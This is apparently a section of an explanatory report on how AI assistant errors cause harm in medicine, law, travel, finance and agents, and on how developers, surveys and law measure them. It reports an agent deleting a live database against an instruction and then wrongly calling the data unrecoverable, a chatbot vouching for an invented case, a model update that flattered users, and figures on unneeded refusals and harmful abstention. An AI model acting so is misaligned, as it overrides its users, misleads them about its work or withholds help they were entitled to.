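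One way to catch invented statements in a summary is to link each statement to its source. NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, did this after studying its own summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can follow the link and check it against the note. Links help much less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link.

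### How much severe harm comes from omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured errors of commission and omission in 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible responses to the cases from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission. For a simple urinary infection, prescribing an opioid would be an error of commission, and failing to order a urine test would be an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given it the most serious rating.

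The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, advice in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases could have led to severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so removing every harmful recommendation would fix fewer than one in five. Some of those recommendations may not be hallucinations, since a model can recommend a real drug for the wrong patient.

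Abstaining would have made things worse. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. A doctor who sends a question to a specialist needs an answer, so the penalty for not answering, in the notation used earlier, is high. A fuller answer would have helped most. That is accuracy in the broad sense of getting the whole task right, which a test with one short answer per question doesn't measure.

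Some of the omissions may be due to how the test was graded. The strict automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the model had implied it but not stated it. Many of the missing items were advice to the patient or arrangements for follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Wu and colleagues also measured what could happen if a doctor treated the AI's advice as a complete plan. No patient received the advice, so the percentages are not rates of injury.

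The study also found problems with repeatability. Specialists approved 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that should not have altered the advice, such as an irrelevant detail in the patient's history. Every system did worse on the variants, but the clinical tools declined less than the general models.

In routine use, omissions are hard to catch because a doctor who reads an incomplete plan sees only correct recommendations. A confidence score for each recommendation would not help, since each one may deserve a high score. The assistant would need to estimate the chance that something important is missing, and the usual calibration tests don't measure that. Wu and colleagues had more success with a second model that reviewed the first one's advice, provided the reviewer was strong. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, probably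 because they made different mistakes.

*IatroBench* (2026) measures harm from omission in a different set of medical scenarios, scoring each reply from 0 (no harm) to 4. Its results suggest that some models withhold more on certain subjects, and more caution would increase the harm these models do. Across nine scenarios about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Claude Opus 0.7. Across ten urgent scenarios, they averaged 0.7 and 0.5. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4, while the other five models scored 1 or 2. Most of these scores come from a single reply, so the averages are more informative than individual scores.

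### Law

Hallucinations in lawyers' use of AI are unusually well documented, nearly all of them in incident records. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The High Court in London dealt with a larger example in June 2025. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Several of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court referred him to his professional regulator.

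Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025 and has grown since. The sanctions include warnings, fines, orders to pay the other side's costs and referrals to a professional body. Many of the people involved were representing themselves.

More people now use AI assistants, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so the database's growth does not show that assistants have become less reliable. To estimate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of court filings, find out which were prepared with AI and check every citation in those.

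Abstaining would have prevented most of the invented citations. Access to a legal database would also help, because the assistant could confirm that each case exists. However, the assistant could still misstate the ruling in a real case.

The lawyer in *Mata* tried to verify a fake case by asking the model that had generated it. A search of any law library's catalogue would have shown that the case did not exist.

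### Customer service and agents

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether the airline was liable for its chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Ontario after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay him.

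Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments because a customer has no reason to think that one part of an airline's website is more accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer conflicted with its own company's documents, so this was a failure of faithfulness that better general knowledge would not have prevented. The chatbot would have done no harm if it had given only the link or passed the question to staff. The conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the case is weak evidence about today's models, though it is much better evidence about the consequences of an error. The airline paid only because one customer kept a screenshot and was willing to pursue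 a claim for a few hundred dollars.

Current general-purpose assistants also make mistakes about travel. When the British consumer group Which? asked about cancelled and delayed flights, Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, though British visitors don't need it. The first error could lead someone to book an expensive replacement flight, while the second could lead them to buy a policy that many people would want anyway.

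An agent can do damage without anyone believing a false statement. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but when he tried Replit's rollback function, it worked.

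Two properties failed here. The agent had Lemkin's instruction and did not act on it, which resembles a memory system that stores a preference and then ignores it. Its statement about recovery was an ordinary hallucination, and if he had believed it, the loss might have become permanent. The agent would have prevented that second harm by saying "I don't know whether this can be undone." But neither abstention nor calibration in answering questions would reliably have prevented the deletion.

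Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate its development database from the live one. This remedy is more dependable than changing the model, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however badly it follows instructions.

### Personal finance

In September 2026, the British company Saturn published an audit of AI answers about subjects such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time. On the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules, the average pass rate was 12%.

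An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so not all of the 57% that failed were false, as the kinds of failure show. The last column shows each share multiplied by 57%.

| Failure | Share of failed answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | ≈10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | ≈21% |
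| Invented a rule | 6.1% | ≈3% |
| Gave outdated guidance | 2.3% | ≈1% |

More than half of the failures were omissions, and about one answer in 30 contained an invented rule. Invented rules may still matter more, because a saver who acts on one could lose a lot of money. But an omitted deadline can also be expensive, and neither kind of failure is easy for her to notice. According to Randall, the wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones.

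Better accuracy would help most here, because many of these answers were on the right track but incomplete. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%, so the people least able to afford an adviser tend to get the worst answers. Saturn, which chose the questions and the strict pass rule, sells technology to financial advisers, who compete with chatbots for clients. That interest doesn't make its figures wrong, but a more lenient rule would have produced a much less alarming headline.

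Which? found that chatbots coped better with simple money questions. All five that it tested could explain the main types of equity release, a way of borrowing against a home. But in Which?'s *Can you trust AI*, ChatGPT did not correct a question that assumed an annual allowance of £25,000 for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real limit was £20,000. A test that uses only questions with correct assumptions would miss this fault, and a user who already believed the wrong figure would have no reason to suspect it.

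### What the records leave out

Invented citations dominate the public record partly because they are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a court case and find that it doesn't exist. Unlike most other errors, they are also read by an opposing lawyer who has every reason to check them. The judge's decision then becomes a public document with names and a date.

Identifying an omission takes an expert who knows what the answer should have included. Wu and colleagues needed 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings to define the right advice for 100 cases. A patient who never hears about a necessary test will probably not connect a later illness with a chatbot's reply. If he does, he may still be unable to show that the test would have changed the outcome.

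Differences in how often errors are discovered can greatly distort the public record. Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers with invented content and 200 with a harmful omission. If one in five inventions is discovered but only one in 200 omissions is, the record will contain ten inventions and one omission. A reader would conclude that invention was ten times as common as omission, when it was a quarter as common.

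Unneeded refusals are even less likely to be recorded. Someone who gets "I can't help with that" usually rephrases the question or goes elsewhere, and newspapers don't report it. Audits can also overlook refusals. The EBU and BBC excluded them from the 2,709 answers behind the 45% figure, although they reported the number separately. There were too few refusals for this to matter much, but the same method applied to a very cautious assistant would leave its main fault out of the main figure. The guide that accompanies the EBU and BBC audit does list refusing legitimate questions as a type of failure.

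Outdated memories are almost absent from this evidence. The audits of news and money used separate questions, with no personal history for the assistant to get wrong. In ordinary use, outdated memories go unreported because users either correct them and carry on or never notice them. The scarcity of recorded memory failures is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare or harmless.

Audits can also overstate harm. Their headline figures often combine serious errors with minor ones, and the organisations that run them may have an interest in the result. Broadcasters, for instance, lose readers to chatbots. Incident records are stronger in this respect because they usually start from a real loss. Neither source gives the average harm per thousand answers for each kind of failure, which is the figure a buyer would most like to have.

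To get better evidence, researchers would have to take a random sample of ordinary use, including refusals, and find out what people did next. For memory, a developer could ask a sample of willing users to read the notes their assistant has stored and mark any that are wrong, outdated or supposed to have been deleted.

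## What users and developers say they put first

In surveys, people say which errors bother them most, which an audit's error counts don't show. Developers also publish documents that describe how an assistant should behave when it is unsure and which faults they tested for before release.

### What Claude's users told Anthropic

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews with people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked what they would most like AI to do for them, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against that wish or their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

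Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The question was about how AI might develop, not the faults of today's assistants, so the 26.7% figure may understate how many people have trouble with errors. In a separate count of everyone who discussed the subject anywhere in the interview, 37% said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 29% had seen this first-hand.

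The survey can't show how respondents rank the four properties, because its "unreliability" category combines hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the work of checking. A lawyer who received an invented case, a saver who received an incomplete answer and an accountant who spent an hour confirming correct figures would all fall into that category. The lawyer would need an assistant that declines to answer when unsure, the saver one that knows more, and the accountant one with confidence scores good enough to show which figures she didn't need to check.

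The categories also overlap. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" created by an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong. This complaint is about calibration, but it appears under misinformation, a category mainly about deepfakes and propaganda.

Anthropic also compared five benefits of AI with their matching harms. Unreliability was the only harm that more people mentioned than its matching benefit, better decisions, which 22% mentioned. People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised these two subjects at nearly twice the average rate. Almost half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions, which is possible if they check the AI output they use.

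Excessive restriction worried 11.7% of people. This category mostly covers safety filters and blocked requests, so it is weak evidence of how people feel when an assistant admits it doesn't know something.

None of the 13 main concerns is about an assistant that forgets or keeps outdated notes. But 13.5% of people most wanted help managing their lives, and many of those who struggle with planning and focus described AI as a support for memory and for finishing tasks. These people depend on memory consistency even if they didn't name it. People asked about the future of AI are also unlikely to think of errors such as a wrong address in a chatbot's notes.

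With 80,508 interviews, chance hardly affects these percentages, but the selection of interviewees does. All of them were active Claude users, so the sample left out anyone who had given up on AI because of its mistakes. Concern about jobs and the economy was the most closely linked to people's overall view of AI, though it was not the most common concern. People named 2.3 concerns on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one.

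### Companies and engineers

Surveys of organisations have produced similar results, with the same weakness. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025. About half of those whose organisations used AI reported at least one bad consequence, and nearly a third of respondents reported one caused by inaccurate output. The survey didn't separate invented facts from outdated or incomplete ones.

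LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and testing agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025. About a third named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents into service, more than named any other obstacle. LangChain's definition of quality includes accuracy, relevance, consistency and keeping to a company's tone and policies, which makes it even broader than Anthropic's category.

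*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study, is more useful because it also covers how engineers respond to the problem. Its survey of 306 practitioners and its 20 case studies found that reliability was the hardest part of development. In response, engineers limited what their agents did without supervision. Sixty-eight per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date, but it still shows that engineers were willing to give up much of an agent's independence to have someone catch its mistakes.

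Developers' reactions to GPT-6.2 suggest they also care about stability. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes complaints about instability, poor communication and more hallucinations. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found it very unstable and odd. Yet it had ranked second on Artificial Analysis's general index, at an average cost of $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

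First impressions from a few well-known users are weak evidence about a model. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored best on repeated easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The complaints may be about longer and messier work, where the problem would not show up in a general index or a set of easy questions.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, makes some rules harder to override than others. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version treats not lying and avoiding factual errors as user-level rules, which apply unless someone with enough authority changes them. Expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions are only guidelines, which the context alone can override. If a customer service company asks for short, plain answers, the model may therefore stop hedging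 more readily than it stops trying to be accurate.

The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Accuracy tests, by contrast, give the same score to no answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking doesn't measure how much worse each outcome is, so it sets no confidence threshold. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −4 for a confident wrong answer. With probability p of being right, a confident answer earns 5p − 4 on average and a hedged answer earns 1.8p − 1. The assistant should then abstain below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 94%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer scored −50 instead, the ranking would be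 the same, but the assistant should answer plainly only when it is more than 99% sure.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, and not to sound more or less confident than it is. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, describes this as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The constitution also states that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Like OpenAI, Anthropic asks for both caution and helpfulness without saying how sure the model must be before it answers.

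### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy percentage. It doesn't treat an ordinary chatbot as high-risk, although the same model could become part of a high-risk system if an employer used it to rank applicants.

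Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Data protection law relates more closely to memory consistency. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can ask a company to correct false data about them and, in many cases, to erase it. The memory systems that Goel and colleagues tested failed to carry out most such requests. The tests don't establish whether any product breaks the law, but a company using such a system would need another way to fulfil these requests.

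The accuracy principle can also apply to invented facts about a person. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about him but not correct the date.

### What system cards measure

The table compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google has since replaced.

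| Developer, model and date | Accuracy | Hallucination | Calibration | Memory across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Right answers to the public AA-Omniscience questions | Wrong answers to the same questions, and a score for misreporting files, tool results or earlier messages | No section, but the card counts abstentions | No section |
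| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Replies in health conversations | Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | No section | No section |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Short factual questions | FACTS, a group of tests that includes answers based on a supplied document | No measure | No measure |

All three developers report some measure of right and wrong answers, but none has a section on calibration or on memory across conversations. They leave a large gap between what they ask for and what they publish. For example, Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence in its constitution, but readers can't tell from the card how often Claude is right when it says it is 80% sure.

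Anthropic's card covers two properties outside the usual four: important omissions, meaning missing facts that the user would clearly have wanted, and how similarly the model behaved when a scenario was run again. Two AI investigators tried out scenarios and scored the results in about 4,100 investigations per model. The scores are averages on a scale up to 10, so they help compare models but don't show how many users would encounter these problems.

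The set of tests also changes from card to card. In April 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview included separate tests for factual hallucinations in several languages, questions with false premises, and input hallucinations. The honesty section of the September card has none of these, although the audit still scores input hallucinations. A buyer therefore could not use the two cards to tell whether Claude had become better at correcting false premises.

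Anthropic's next card contains a remark about calibration but no measurement of it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model on biology problems. The card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because the model overestimated how original small changes to existing work were. This is useful for scientists to know, but it concerns how the model judges ideas and includes no stated probabilities to check.

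OpenAI has also changed its hallucination test. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a second model with web access looked for factual errors. The GPT-6 Astra card uses conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include the same kind of test.

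Flagged conversations come from real failures, which makes them a good source of difficult cases. But they contain only errors that a user noticed. A saver who never learns that the assistant left out a deadline can't flag the reply, so a model could score better on this test without making fewer of the errors that users are least able to catch. The older test could find those errors as long as the grading model recognised them.

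Two results from the same document can be hard to combine when the tests used different settings. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which reflects most use, and its capability tests at the highest. People who use the lowest setting may therefore get less accurate answers than the capability scores suggest.

Even the same benchmark can give different numbers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave 57 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 public AA-Omniscience questions. Artificial Analysis used the full test and found a margin of 43 per 100 for Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. The public questions may be easier, or some of them may have been in the training data. Fable's safeguards also pass some questions to other models.

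Developers choose which results to publish as well as which tests to run. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a website for its safety results, which it described as a subset of its evaluations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Launch announcements are more selective. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, has a section on factuality. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on factuality. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has none either, although Fable 5.2 later led AA-Omniscience for accuracy.

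### Trade-offs in released models

OpenAI has defended accepting slightly lower accuracy in return for far fewer false answers. It compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini and argued that ranking them by accuracy alone would favour the worse model.

When Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023, it advertised half as many false statements as before and a greater willingness to decline when unsure. Four months later, it advertised fewer refusals for Claude 3 and acknowledged that earlier models had often refused without good reason. Those refusals were mainly about safety, not missing knowledge, but a user who gets no answer may not care about the difference.

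More recently, Anthropic's models have become more willing to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's summary presents this as a test result and doesn't state whether the company intended it.

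Artificial Analysis saw the same change between the two Fable versions, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction not to guess when confidence is low.

A model can also become less reliable while its developer is improving something else. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, abstentions fell from about 5% to 4%.

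OpenAI doesn't call this a trade-off, and the change in factual answers may have been an unintended effect of retraining. Most people would accept losing two points on obscure trivia in exchange for much better replies to someone in danger. The example still shows why a developer has to repeat its factual tests after every update, even one unrelated to facts.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in the usual tests and in trials with users. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, which fits later experiments in which stored notes made models repeat a user's mistakes.

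### Why published tests leave so much out

Developers tolerate guessing partly because users dislike getting no answer, as Nahar and colleagues found. A company can easily measure user satisfaction every day, while the harm from a believable error may appear months later or never. Training on satisfaction ratings can cause problems, as it did with the GPT-4o update, though the problem there was flattery rather than invented facts.

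Errors also harm some customers more than others, so one level of caution can't suit them all. Developers therefore leave much of the decision about how cautious a model should be to the companies that build products on it.

This is a good reason not to set one threshold for everybody, but it makes the lack of published calibration results harder to defend. A pharmacy that wants answers only above 98% confidence needs to know whether the model is right about 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. Without published figures, each customer has to run the same test, and a small company may not run it at all.

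System cards leave out memory, probably because it is part of the product rather than the model. The same model may have one kind of memory in a chat app, another in a customer's software and none through the API, and the developer can change any of these without releasing a new model. But developers can test more than the model alone. Anthropic ran part of its September audit with its safety filters switched on, including the step that passes some conversations to another model, to see how the whole system behaved. It could test Claude's memory in the same way, by having simulated users say they have moved house, correct a mistake and ask Claude to forget an old address.
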